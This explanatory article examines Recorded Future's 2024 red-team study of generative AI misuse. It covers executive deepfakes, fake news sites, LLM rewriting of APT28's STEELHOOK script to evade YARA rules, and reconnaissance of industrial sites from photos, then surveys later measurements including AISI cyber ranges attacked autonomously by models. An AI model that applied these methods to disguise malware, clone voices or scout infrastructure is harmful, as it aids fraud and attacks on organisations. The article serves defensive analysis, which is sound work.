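# Recorded Future's 2024 Red-Team Study of Malicious Uses of Generative AI

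## Who made the study and how it was designed

Recorded Future's *Adversarial Intelligence* (2024) is a report on how criminals, spies and propagandists might use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound and video on request. Insikt Group, the threat research division of the American security company Recorded Future, published it on 19 March 2024. Its staff tested four kinds of attack using AI models that anyone could obtain, and judged that attackers were most likely to take up targeted deepfakes and influence operations that year. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person, in this study a company executive. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to sway public opinion, often through fake news sites. The other two uses were disguising malicious software and gathering information about industrial sites from public images. According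 to the press release, reproduced in Cybersecurity Asia's *Identifying Deepfakes & Influence Ops*, these are more advanced and likely to benefit as generative AI improves.

### The company and its researchers

Christopher Ahlberg launched Recorded Future in 2009 with the help of his former professor Staffan Truvé. Recorded Future's *Our Story* lists Google Ventures and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, as the first investors. The private equity firm Insight Partners owned the company at the time of the study. Six months later, Mastercard (2024) agreed to buy it for $2.65 billion. Mastercard reported that Recorded Future had more than 1,900 clients, including the governments of 45 countries and over half of the hundred largest American companies.

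These clients pay for threat intelligence. NIST's *threat intelligence*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, reserves the term for information about threats that someone has gathered, analysed and put into enough context to support a decision. IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* distinguishes data, such as a list of malicious internet addresses, from intelligence, such as an assessment of which adversary is likely to target a given organisation and by what techniques. Insikt Group's main judgement about 2024 is intelligence in this sense because it is a forecast, made on incomplete evidence, for people who must decide where to spend a security budget.

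Insikt Group started in May 2017 and has mostly studied hackers in China, North Korea, Russia and Iran. Its analysts had also written about AI in Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023), which came out eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *I, Chatbot* said that governments could abuse the chatbot for espionage and disruptive attacks but that cybercriminals were the more immediate threat.

The subtitle of the 2024 report calls the work "red teaming". In the original security sense, a red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation so that the organisation can improve its defences, according to NIST's *red team*. AI companies have borrowed the term for attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of their own models, usually before release. Insikt Group used it more loosely than in either of these senses. Its staff took models already on the market or free to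 download and asked what an attacker could do with them. The nearest thing to a target was Recorded Future itself, whose executives were imitated in a fake conference call shown in one published screenshot.

### What attackers were doing by February 2024

Five weeks before the study appeared, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that five hacking groups with ties to governments had been using OpenAI's large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, including computer code. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiles two Chinese groups, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and others call APT28 or Fancy Bear, is linked to a unit of Russian military intelligence. It had asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, subjects that may bear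 on the war in Ukraine. It had also sought help with basic scripts, short programs that automate tasks such as handling files.

The other groups' requests were about as modest. The North Korean hackers looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text probably for use in spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular recipient). The Iranian group generated phishing emails, including one in the name of an international development agency. One of the Chinese groups asked for code that looked malicious, and the model refused.

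Microsoft concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and said that it and OpenAI had found no significant attacks that used the LLMs they monitored closely. OpenAI closed the hackers' accounts. Citing OpenAI's earlier tests with outside security experts, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) said that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could do with public tools that use no AI.

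However, a provider can monitor little beyond the services it runs, so OpenAI's records would not have shown a fraudster cloning a voice with software on his own computer. Much of what Insikt Group tested was also beyond OpenAI's monitoring. The disclosure and the study overlapped most in reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an attack. The Hacker News' *From Deepfakes to Malware* (2024) reported APT28's questions about satellites and radar alongside Insikt Group's finding that AI could extract details of industrial equipment from public pictures.

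### Four tests with ordinary tools

Threat analysts and research engineers worked together on four tests. In the first, they imitated executives with deepfakes. In the second, they simulated an influence operation that used copies of legitimate websites. In the third, they altered malware to evade YARA rules, patterns that malware analysts write to recognise a file. In the fourth, they used public photographs, video and aerial imagery to locate facilities and identify industrial control systems, the devices and software that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. The team had some success in every test but also ran into a limit.

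Besides LLMs, the team used multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text, and text-to-speech models, which turn writing into spoken audio and can sometimes imitate a particular voice. Some of these were off-the-shelf products. Others were open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without the maker's supervision. The team did not fine-tune any of the models, meaning they did not train them further on examples of the task. Recorded Future says this was because the researchers wanted to mimic the resources that attackers might realistically have.

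Using open models was a sensible choice for a forecast about the coming nine months. Most fraudsters do not train models. If an attack needs only a free download and a minute of someone's recorded speech, a very large number of people can attempt it, and that number matters more to a company's finance department than what a laboratory could achieve. The team also judged the best open models nearly as effective as the state of the art. That gap has stayed small. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put it at less than a year. Closing accounts, as OpenAI did in February 2024, also cannot stop an attacker who runs a model on their own machine.

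The same choice leaves out attackers with money and patience. An intelligence service could, in principle, fine-tune a coding model on its own malware or train a voice model on many hours of a minister's speeches. A competent criminal group might also manage it, since fine-tuning an open model costs far less than building one. So where Insikt Group reports that a model fell short, the result applies to attackers who use the model as released, and a better-equipped attacker might have got further.

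Recorded Future's public summary and press release do not name the models or give the prompts, the number of trials or the standard for success. The company refers readers to the full report for how each test was done. These omissions matter most for the mixed results, because "the model struggled" could mean that it failed once in ten attempts or nine times, and a defender would plan differently for each.

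### Demonstration, uplift and observed use

A framework published later in 2024 helps show where such tests fit in research on malicious use. In *The PPOu Framework*, a paper for a conference on AI and ethics, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) asked how researchers can tell whether bad actors are likely to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. They divided the work into three stages, whose initials form the framework's name.

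The first step is to establish plausibility, meaning whether the system can be used for a given malicious purpose at all, even once. Researchers usually test this by red teaming, which is quick and does not require them to carry out the whole crime, because success at something close to it can be enough. For example, a test in which researchers imitate their own executives on a conference call can be informative without anyone losing money.

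In the second stage, performance, researchers measure the system's quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and compare the results with what people achieve by other means. The field uses the term "uplift" for how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can do the job with AI than without it. An attacker who can already do the job quickly with a search engine has little reason to switch to AI.

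The last stage, observed use, covers what people actually do with generative AI, who does it, and how often. Evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their users, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. The February 2024 disclosure is an example. This evidence is direct, but attackers hide their activity, so the known cases may differ systematically from the unknown ones.

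Insikt Group's study belongs mainly to the first stage. It is a demonstration, a test that shows something can be done, with no comparison group. To measure uplift in the website test, for instance, the researchers would have had to give the same job to people with and without AI, then compare how long they took and how many readers the results fooled. Nothing in the public account suggests that they did.

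Goldstein and Sastry illustrate this gap with a cautionary example from 2023, when students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise made an impression on policymakers and the press, but it had not tested whether the students would have done as well with Google. Later studies that did examine uplift had less clear-cut results.

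One of Insikt Group's claims does address the second stage. According to Cybersecurity Asia, the company expected the cost of producing content for influence operations to be 100 times lower than with troll farms and human writers. This is a prediction about uplift, and the press release does not show the calculation. Nor does it state whether the figure accounts for text that a propagandist has to discard or the risk of discovery. Both affect the savings, and a cost model that Goldstein and Sastry cite includes them.

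The study's analysts repeatedly found places where a human had to step in, and they expected heavy investment in deepfakes and generative AI to strengthen attackers at every level of resources. "Limited but growing uplift" is a fair summary of the tone of these judgements, but it is a reader's interpretation, since the study didn't measure the size of the advantage or its growth.

A successful demonstration is also much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the team made a convincing fake, then someone can make one, but a model that fails at a task today may manage it with a better prompt, an extra tool or another attempt, and testers rarely know when they have tried enough. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. Fine-tuning is one way to check, because a model that still fails after training on the task is unlikely to succeed without it. Insikt Group had ruled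 out fine-tuning for the sake of realism, so the limits it lists are better read as the limits of ordinary tools in early 2024.

The study's forecast that attackers would favour deepfakes and influence operations in 2024 is a claim about actual use, which no number of successful tests can establish. Goldstein and Sastry warn of mirroring, which is assuming that adversaries will misuse a technology as the analyst would. In their example, American officials in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Insikt Group had some protection against this error because its analysts track real attackers. The summary does not show how far that experience, rather than the test results, shaped the ranking.

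### The company's interest in the result

Recorded Future sells protection against the threats it describes in the study. The company's *An Inside Look at How Insikt Group Produces Leading Threat Research* says that customer requirements help decide what Insikt Group studies and that the group also drives improvements to the company's products. The 2024 study came with advice to invest in behavioural detection, which spots malware by what it does when it runs. In April 2025 Recorded Future (2025) launched Malware Intelligence, a paid service that writes YARA rules automatically, and advertised it as an answer to attackers who modify malware with AI.

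Recorded Future's commercial motive doesn't make the demonstrations false. It could more easily affect the choice of subject, the emphasis and the forecast than whether a cloned voice sounds right. The company also said things that a firm intent only on alarm would have left out. Each of the four findings comes with a stated limit, and the spokesperson told the press that complex YARA rules, along with two other common kinds of detection rule, would "almost certainly remain reliable indicators" of malware for the foreseeable future. The other main sources in early 2024 had interests too. OpenAI had reason to find that its models gave hackers little help, and Microsoft recommended one of its own AI security products in its post.

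The people behind the study are hard to identify. The report is credited to Insikt Group as a whole, IT Brief's *Recorded Future reveals potential AI exploitation in 2024* quotes an anonymous spokesperson, and The Hacker News spoke to an unnamed analyst. Researchers who track criminals and state hackers have ordinary reasons to stay anonymous, but it means readers cannot check these analysts' forecasting records. This is a bigger problem for the prediction for 2024 than for the tests, which another team could repeat if it knew the models and the method.

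## The four tests and what each found

### Deepfakes of executives

Insikt Group staged its fake conference call to test whether a fraudster could imitate a company's leaders with free software and public recordings. It found that this was possible with recorded deepfakes. According to Cybersecurity Asia, open models could produce them from executives' online interviews and presentations, using a clip of less than a minute.

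Voice-cloning software takes a sample of someone's speech, picks up what makes the speaker recognisable, such as pitch and accent, and generates new speech with the same qualities from any text the operator types. Video models do something similar with faces. Fortune (2025) explains that recent models separate a person's identity from their movements, so an actor's nods and blinks can animate someone else's face.

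In its press release, Recorded Future describes using clips to "train" the models, which seems to conflict with its statement that the team did no fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that the team gave short samples to ready-made cloning tools, which can imitate a voice without lengthy training.

People still had to find the audio and clean it up. A conference recording may contain applause, music or an interviewer talking over the executive, and a clone made from a poor sample will sound poor. A fraudster also has to decide whom to call and what to say. Astranova and Issa (2024), in *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?*, describe the preparation for an exercise that the security company Mandiant ran for a client in late 2023. With permission, Mandiant's team cloned the voice of one of the client's security staff, though only to what Astranova and Issa call a "passable level of realism". The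 team then collected employees' job titles and phone numbers, picked people likely to recognise the voice, and built a story around a recent failure at one of the client's suppliers. After several calls went to voicemail, an administrator answered with "Hey boss, what's up?", clicked past two security warnings and ran the team's file.

Live cloning was harder because of delay. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second in conversation, so an impostor who types a reply and waits several seconds for the software to voice it will arouse suspicion. Software that converts the impostor's own speech removes the typing, but it still has to take in some sound before it can produce any. For live video at 25 frames a second, the computer also has to produce each picture of the face within 40 milliseconds and match the lips to the words. These time limits don't apply to a recording,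 because the operator can let the computer spend an hour on one minute of video and throw away the bad takes.

Insikt Group judged that such delays likely limited open models in streaming audio and video. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes* (2025) also cites delays as the reason older cloning methods were weak in live calls.

An attacker who wanted speed could use a commercial voice-cloning service, but the provider might check for consent, for example by requiring a recording of the voice's owner reading a statement of agreement. Insikt Group thought that live cloning would "almost certainly" require attackers to get past such checks. Biometric Update reported in March 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI were still withholding their voice-cloning tools from wide release for fear of misuse.

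In early 2024, a fraudster could choose between free tools that were too slow and fast tools whose providers asked questions. Neither obstacle was likely to last, since software gets faster and a careless provider can skip the questions. *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* (Lasa, Alobera and López, 2025) describes real-time voice cloning, which the security company NCC Group demonstrated in September 2025.

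Recorded Future's summary does not state whether the fake conference call was live or recorded, or whether anyone outside the team believed it was real. Recorded clips seem more likely, given the trouble with live cloning.

### Fake news and government websites

In the simulated influence operation, the team used AI for both the articles and the appearance of a fake news site. For the articles, models could write disinformation in quantity, adapt it to a particular audience and sustain a complicated story. They could also select real photographs to match the text, so the operator wouldn't have to search for them.

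Writing long articles had been a bottleneck for propagandists. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023) explained that operators short of time take risky shortcuts or hire outsiders, either of which can expose the operation. It predicted that models able to write such text in seconds would remove the need for both. By the time Insikt Group published its test, a network probably run from Russia was already using language models to fill fake news sites, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024).

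The appearance of the sites took more human effort. To pass for a real newspaper or ministry, a site needs a convincing template, which includes the logo, typefaces, menus and page layout. AI could help a person copy these, but Insikt Group found that making a believable template still took significant human work. An attacker has to build the template only once, so this work matters much less for a site with ten thousand articles than for one with ten. It would slow an operator more if the authorities kept closing sites and the operator had to keep opening new ones.

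Recorded Future's forecast of a 100-fold fall in cost covers only the content, so the percentage saving on a whole campaign would be smaller. Consider a hypothetical $100,000 campaign that spends $40,000 on writing and $60,000 on everything else, such as websites, fake accounts and promotion. A 100-fold cut would reduce the writing bill to $400 and the total to $60,400, a saving of about 40%. If writing became only ten times cheaper, it would cost $4,000 and the total would be $64,000, a saving of 36%. If writing takes up a share *s* of the budget and becomes *k* times cheaper, the campaign saves *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) of its total cost, which cannot exceed *s* however large *k* becomes.

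The factor of 100 is consistent with an earlier cost model. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) starts from the reported wages and output of Russian troll farms, where paid staff post propaganda. It estimates that a short social media post costs about $0.44 when a person writes it and between $0.0006 and $0.024 when a model writes it with no human involved, which makes the automated post about 18 to 730 times cheaper.

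But the same cost model gives much smaller savings when people check the text before it goes out, as its author expected most campaigns to do. If a reviewer can read four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and three of the four are usable, the labour cost of each post falls by two-thirds. The author estimated that a highly reliable AI model would save up to 70%, and that AI would begin to save money once about one draft in four was usable.

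On these figures, Recorded Future's forecast is plausible for unreviewed text but far too high for text that someone reviews. The comparison is rough because the cost model covers short posts, while Insikt Group produced whole articles. Recorded Future also qualified its forecast with "likely" and gave no date. FutureCIO's *Study warns against malicious use cases of AI in 2024* dropped the qualification and presented the fall in cost as something attackers could already achieve.

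### Malware rewritten to escape detection

Malware researchers use YARA rules at every stage of their analysis, according to Portland State University's *YARA and YARA-X*. A file matches a rule if it meets the rule's condition, which is usually about pieces of text or raw bytes. The simplest useful condition is that a certain phrase appears somewhere in the file. According to the official YARA documentation, more demanding rules can combine several patterns, leave gaps for parts that vary, count how often a pattern occurs, specify its position, or set a limit on the file's size.

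A rule that looks for fixed text is brittle because small changes in wording can defeat it. Suppose a publisher looks for stolen copies of a lemon cake recipe by searching the web for the sentence "Fold in the zest of two lemons." The search will miss a copy that says "Stir in the grated peel of two lemons," although the cake is the same. If the publisher instead searches for short pages that contain at least six of the recipe's eight ingredients in the right quantities, the copyist has to change much more to escape, and some of the changes will spoil the cake.

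Behavioural detection looks at what a program does. A program that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere, and security software can watch for that however the code is written. But the program has to start running before its behaviour can be detected, and legitimate software sometimes does suspicious things. For example, a backup program also reads many files and sends them elsewhere. Still, because attackers use malware for what it does, it is harder for them to change its behaviour than to change how it is written.

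Insikt Group tested whether an LLM could alter STEELHOOK, malware linked to the Russian group APT28, to evade YARA rules. *Ongoing ITG05 operations leverage evolving malware arsenal in global campaigns* (Fasulo, Zaboeva and Mühr, 2024) describes STEELHOOK as a simple script that steals data from the Chrome and Edge browsers. The team gave the LLM the script and the YARA rules that detected it, and asked for a version that would evade the rules, run without errors and do the same job. The Hacker News reported that the altered malware evaded simple string-based rules, which match fixed text.

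The test favoured the attacker because STEELHOOK is small and the model had the rules it needed to evade. Researchers publish many YARA rules online, but attackers would have more trouble obtaining a particular company's private rules. In the published description, Insikt Group's staff submitted the script to the model, so the test also fell short of what Recorded Future called "self-augmenting malware", a name that suggests a program that rewrites itself. Such a program would need access to a model during the attack and a way to check the new version.

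Even with a person in charge, the models had trouble writing code with correct syntax and keeping a program working after disguising it. The second problem is more serious for an attacker. Ordinary programming tools flag syntax errors at once, but a disguised program can run without errors and no longer steal anything, which the attacker will learn only by testing it. A broken program is no threat even if it evades YARA, so the important figure is how many versions both escaped detection and still worked. Recorded Future's public summary and press release do not give this number.

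Another limit was the amount of text a model can take in at one time, which large malware projects exceeded. When The Hacker News raised this, an Insikt Group analyst replied that attackers could get around the limit because some AI tools already accepted uploaded files and could work through a whole software project. Such tools could get a large program into a model, but that doesn't show the model could then alter the program without breaking it. The team had seen models fail at this with much less code.

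### Reconnaissance from public images

In the last test, multimodal models could help locate industrial sites and identify their control systems from images. Such images can reveal details including the equipment's manufacturer, model and software version, according to Recorded Future, as quoted by The Hacker News. Models could also help show how one piece of equipment connected to others in view.

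An ordinary publicity photograph can contain many details useful to an attacker. A picture of an engineer in a control room might show a label on a cabinet, a version number on a screen and, through the window, a river and a bridge that narrow down the location. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they may let an attacker work out which plant runs which equipment and look up that equipment's known weaknesses before touching the plant's network.

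Insikt Group found that human analysts still had to turn these details into something an attacker could use. The photograph may be years old, and the cabinet may since have been removed. Even if the device is correctly identified, an attacker still needs to know whether it can be reached from outside and what would happen if it failed. Engineers often install separate safety systems that a picture doesn't show, so an attacker relying on the image alone could easily misjudge how much damage he could do.

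Recorded Future said that producing targeting data "at scale" remained challenging. This limit matters most to an attacker who wants to survey hundreds of sites and pick the weakest. A spy service interested in one power station can assign an analyst to it, and a model that sorts through thousands of pictures may already be useful to that analyst.

### The advice and the judgements to check

Recorded Future told organisations to treat their executives' voices and faces, their websites and branding, and their public images as part of their attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can use as a way in. The practical advice differs because an organisation can hide some of these but not others.

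Executives who give interviews cannot withdraw the recordings of their voices, so the advice on deepfakes concerns procedure. Before large payments or other sensitive operations, staff should confirm the request through several channels other than conference calls and internet telephony, such as encrypted messages or email. Astranova and Issa recommend hanging up and calling back on a number the company has already verified. They also suggest code words for executives and key staff, agreed outside the company's own systems so that an intruder cannot find them there. These measures work however good the fake is. Astranova and Issa also suggest training staff to listen for strange pauses and clicks, but this will help less as cloning improves.

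Media companies and public bodies should watch for copies of their branding and content, because their names make a fake site more credible. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies in sensitive industries should review public pictures of their equipment and remove what they can. Checking pictures before publication is more effective, because they can't recall a photograph that others have saved.

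The company advised adding behavioural detection to other layers of defence against rewritten malware. It expected complex YARA rules, Sigma rules and Snort rules to stay reliable. Sigma rules search system logs for suspicious events and Snort rules inspect network traffic, so both can catch malware by its actions even when its code has changed.

Several of the study's statements are specific enough to compare with later events. Recorded Future made them with varying confidence, and some describe only the models of early 2024.

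| Judgement in March 2024 | Confidence and period | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted deepfakes and influence operations are the likeliest malicious uses of AI | "Most probable"; 2024 | Known cases of misuse in 2024, sorted by type |
| Content for influence operations will become 100 times cheaper than human writing | "Likely"; no date | Cost per usable article, including any human review |
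| Attackers need to get past commercial consent checks for live cloning, because open models are too slow | "Almost certainly" for the checks, "likely" for the delay; early 2024 | Live conversations using open models without noticeable delay |
| Models struggle to keep malware working after they disguise it | Test finding; early 2024 | Share of rewritten programs that both escape detection and work |
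| Human analysts must turn details from images into usable targeting information | Test finding; early 2024 | Accurate assessments of many sites by a model alone |
| Behavioural rules, such as Sigma and Snort, and complex YARA rules stay reliable | "Almost certainly"; foreseeable future | Detection rates for malware rewritten with AI |

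## What later controlled studies measured

Since Insikt Group's demonstrations, researchers have measured several of the same abilities. They mostly used newer, often commercial models, so their results can't show how well the free tools of early 2024 performed. The results do give a better idea of how strong each ability is and how useful it is to an attacker.

### How often listeners accept a cloned voice

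*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) measured how often listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two recorded answers each, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that sold instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and judged whether the same person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. They judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

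Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger experiment with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 celebrities, cloned with a different commercial system. Listeners matched the clone to its source in only 59% of responses. But they also did much worse with real recordings than listeners in the smaller experiment, based on the "same speaker" answers in both.

| What listeners compared | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all responses) |
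|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh took their recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, and a person can sound quite different from one to the next. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered every prompt through the same web application, which probably made their clips more alike. A fairer measure places the clone on a scale from a stranger to the real speaker. If listeners answer "same" at rate *c* for clones, *r* for real recordings of one person and *d* for different people, the clone's position on that scale is (*c* − *d*) / (*r* − *d*). This is 81% in the first experiment and 77% in the second, much closer than 83% and 59%, although the comparison is rough because one experiment's figures are medians and the other's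 are pooled responses.

The bottom row of the table also gives a rough idea of uplift. A fraudster without AI could ask an accomplice of the right age and accent to make the call, and listeners accepted such a voice 11% of the time in one experiment and 26% in the other. A gifted mimic might do better, but neither experiment included one.

Warning people to listen for fakes doesn't help much. Barrington and colleagues gave another 300 listeners single clips and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, so they mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes. Half the clips were fake, whereas fake calls in an ordinary office are rare. If 10 calls in 10,000 were fake and staff judged them as these listeners did, they would catch about 6 of the fakes and wrongly accuse more than 3,200 genuine callers. In practice,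 they would soon become less suspicious and miss more fakes.

The victim of a fake executive call often knows the executive, while most of these listeners did not know the speakers. Even with celebrities, Tang and Groh's listeners picked out the right name in only about a fifth of trials. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a voice well, such as partners and friends, may be harder to fool. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. It is unclear how much familiarity protects a colleague, who may know a voice mainly from video calls.

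Both experiments used prerecorded clips, averaging 5 seconds in one and 12 in the other. They support Insikt Group's finding that recorded clones can be convincing, but they did not test its doubts about live cloning. A longer conversation might help either the victim or the fraudster. With longer clips, Barrington and colleagues' listeners got better at telling real voices from artificial ones, but they also became more likely to judge that two clips came from the same person.

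### What AI did for a propaganda site

Insikt Group simulated its influence operation, but the operators of DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed news site, ran a real one and started using AI partway through. Journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a larger propaganda network. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared nearly 23,000 of its articles from before and after the switch to AI. The site's output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the articles lost none of their perceived credibility or persuasiveness.

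This before-and-after comparison is better evidence about propagandists than any simulation because the operators had their own deadlines, budget and reasons for using AI. But it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. If the operators also hired an editor or received more money that autumn, some of the growth would have happened without AI. Comparing the site with a similar one that never adopted AI would help, although that site could have grown or shrunk for its own reasons. The result on persuasiveness also applies to an article that someone reads, so publishing twice as many articles would persuade twice as many people only if the additional ones found readers.

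The doubling is in output per site, while Recorded Future's forecast that content would become 100 times cheaper concerns cost per article, so the doubling does not show that the forecast was off by a factor of 50. If an operator spends a budget *B* on content and each article costs *c*, the site publishes *B*/*c* articles. Output doubles if the cost halves and the budget stays the same. It also doubles if the cost falls by a factor of 100 and the operator cuts the content budget to 2% of what it was, perhaps to pay for promotion or more sites, or if the budget doubles and the cost stays the same.

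An operator may also have no use for a hundred times more articles. A supposed local newspaper that publishes thousands of stories a day looks odd, and somebody still has to choose the subjects. To test the forecast, researchers would need the operators' financial accounts, or at least their staff numbers and hours before and after they adopted AI. The DCWeekly study does show that a working propaganda operation could use AI to publish much more without its articles becoming less convincing, which was the part of Insikt Group's finding that mattered most to defenders.

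### Malware that still works after rewriting

The 2024 malware test gave no figure for the share of rewritten programs that both escape detection and still work. *LLMalMorph* (2025) comes close to supplying one. Its researchers used an open model, without fine-tuning it, to make 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples. Of these variants, 73% were detected by fewer antivirus engines than the originals were. Detection typically fell by 10 to 15% for three complex samples and by 31% for a simple one. In four samples where the researchers checked, at least 66% of the variants that evaded detection still did what the original did.

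These are modest gains for an attacker. If 40 antivirus engines recognised the original program, a 15% reduction would leave 34 that still did. The engines also relied mainly on what a file contains, so the experiment did little to test Insikt Group's advice about behavioural detection. When code would not compile, a team member with malware expertise repaired it by hand. The researchers kept these repairs to a minimum and thought that an attacker with ordinary programming knowledge could make them, but Insikt Group had found the same kind of human work necessary a year earlier.

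### How closely a model can place a photograph

Tests of photo location usually give a model a picture, ask where it was taken, and measure how far the guess is from the true location. *Not Where You Think* (2026) ran this test on ordinary images with two of the smaller commercial models. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of the images within 1 km and 58% within 25 km, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17% and 48% within those distances.

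In *Not Where You Think*, Gemini's median error was 9 km, but its average error was 521 km because it occasionally picked the wrong continent and missed by thousands of kilometres. An attacker who needs one site would have to check the answer, since a wildly wrong guess can look just like a good one. *ERGeoBench* (2026) also found occasional very large errors, as well as a sharp drop in accuracy between naming the country and finding the place to within 1 km.

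The choice of pictures strongly affects the score. A year earlier, *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the best models placed up to 49% of street-level images within 1 km, almost twice Gemini's share on ordinary images. Street scenes contain clues such as signs, road markings and shopfronts. A photograph taken inside an industrial plant may have none of these, though a chimney or a cooling tower would help.

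Unlike *Not Where You Think*, *GeoAgent* (2026) compared models with people, in a test where the models could move through a scene and look around. The best model had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time, compared with human reference figures of 996 km and 7%. People who miss by almost 1,000 km are probably not specialists. The uplift would be smaller for an intelligence service, which has analysts who locate photographs for a living, but it could be close to the full difference for a criminal who has no such analyst.

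How much precision an attacker needs depends on the target. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, which a person can search on a satellite map in minutes. A radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres, which is far too much to search for a small pumping station but could be enough to identify a large power station if it is the only one in the area.

These results measure only how well models identify locations. Insikt Group also tested identifying the industrial control systems in a picture. Recognising a controller from its casing takes knowledge of manufacturers' products, so a model could be excellent at one task and poor at the other.

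### An attack on a whole network

Each of the 2024 tests covered one task within a larger operation, with people doing the rest. By 2026 the strongest models could carry out a long attack on a simulated network by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this with cyber ranges, networks that experts build for practice attacks. One range imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

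AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than the earlier range and, unlike that range, no planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

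Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of such a run. But even 78% would be far above the 3 in 10 that the best model achieved in April on a much easier network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. An error in the network's setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest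 security updates. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which makes it unlike most companies' systems.

Even so, models have improved greatly since 2024. Those Insikt Group tested had trouble keeping one disguised program working, while the OpenAI models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, ran experiments and repaired their own tools when these failed. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older models, because Insikt Group used only what was available to an ordinary attacker, who can't ask OpenAI to remove a model's safeguards.

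He could wait for an equally capable open model. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in its internal evaluations, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. If the 2025 lag held, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-2027 or a little later. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

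### From a laboratory result to a successful attack

An experiment usually measures one step of a crime, but the crime succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a fraudster calls finance departments with a cloned voice. The right person answers half the time, accepts the voice 80% of the time, skips the recommended call-back 20% of the time, and works with a bank that lets half of such payments through. These invented figures multiply to a success rate of 4%. Researchers have measured the voice step best, but a perfect clone would raise the success rate only to 5%, whereas a company that always called back would reduce it to zero.

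Repeated calls can also make a weak attack worthwhile. If each call has a 4% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 100 independent calls has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and AI could make that many calls cheap. However, calls to the same company aren't independent, since one suspicious employee can warn the others.

Failed attempts also have few consequences on a cyber range, where a model can try something easily detected, fail, and try something else. On a defended network, the first attempt may alert a response team that disconnects the machine and changes the passwords. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Adding human defenders would make the tests more realistic, though the results would then depend partly on the defenders' skill.

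But laboratory tests can also underestimate attackers. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it noted that human guidance, a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. Many organisations are easier targets than Zero Energy because they have forgotten servers, old software and employees who click on malicious links, and attackers can choose the weakest.

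## What attackers were later seen doing

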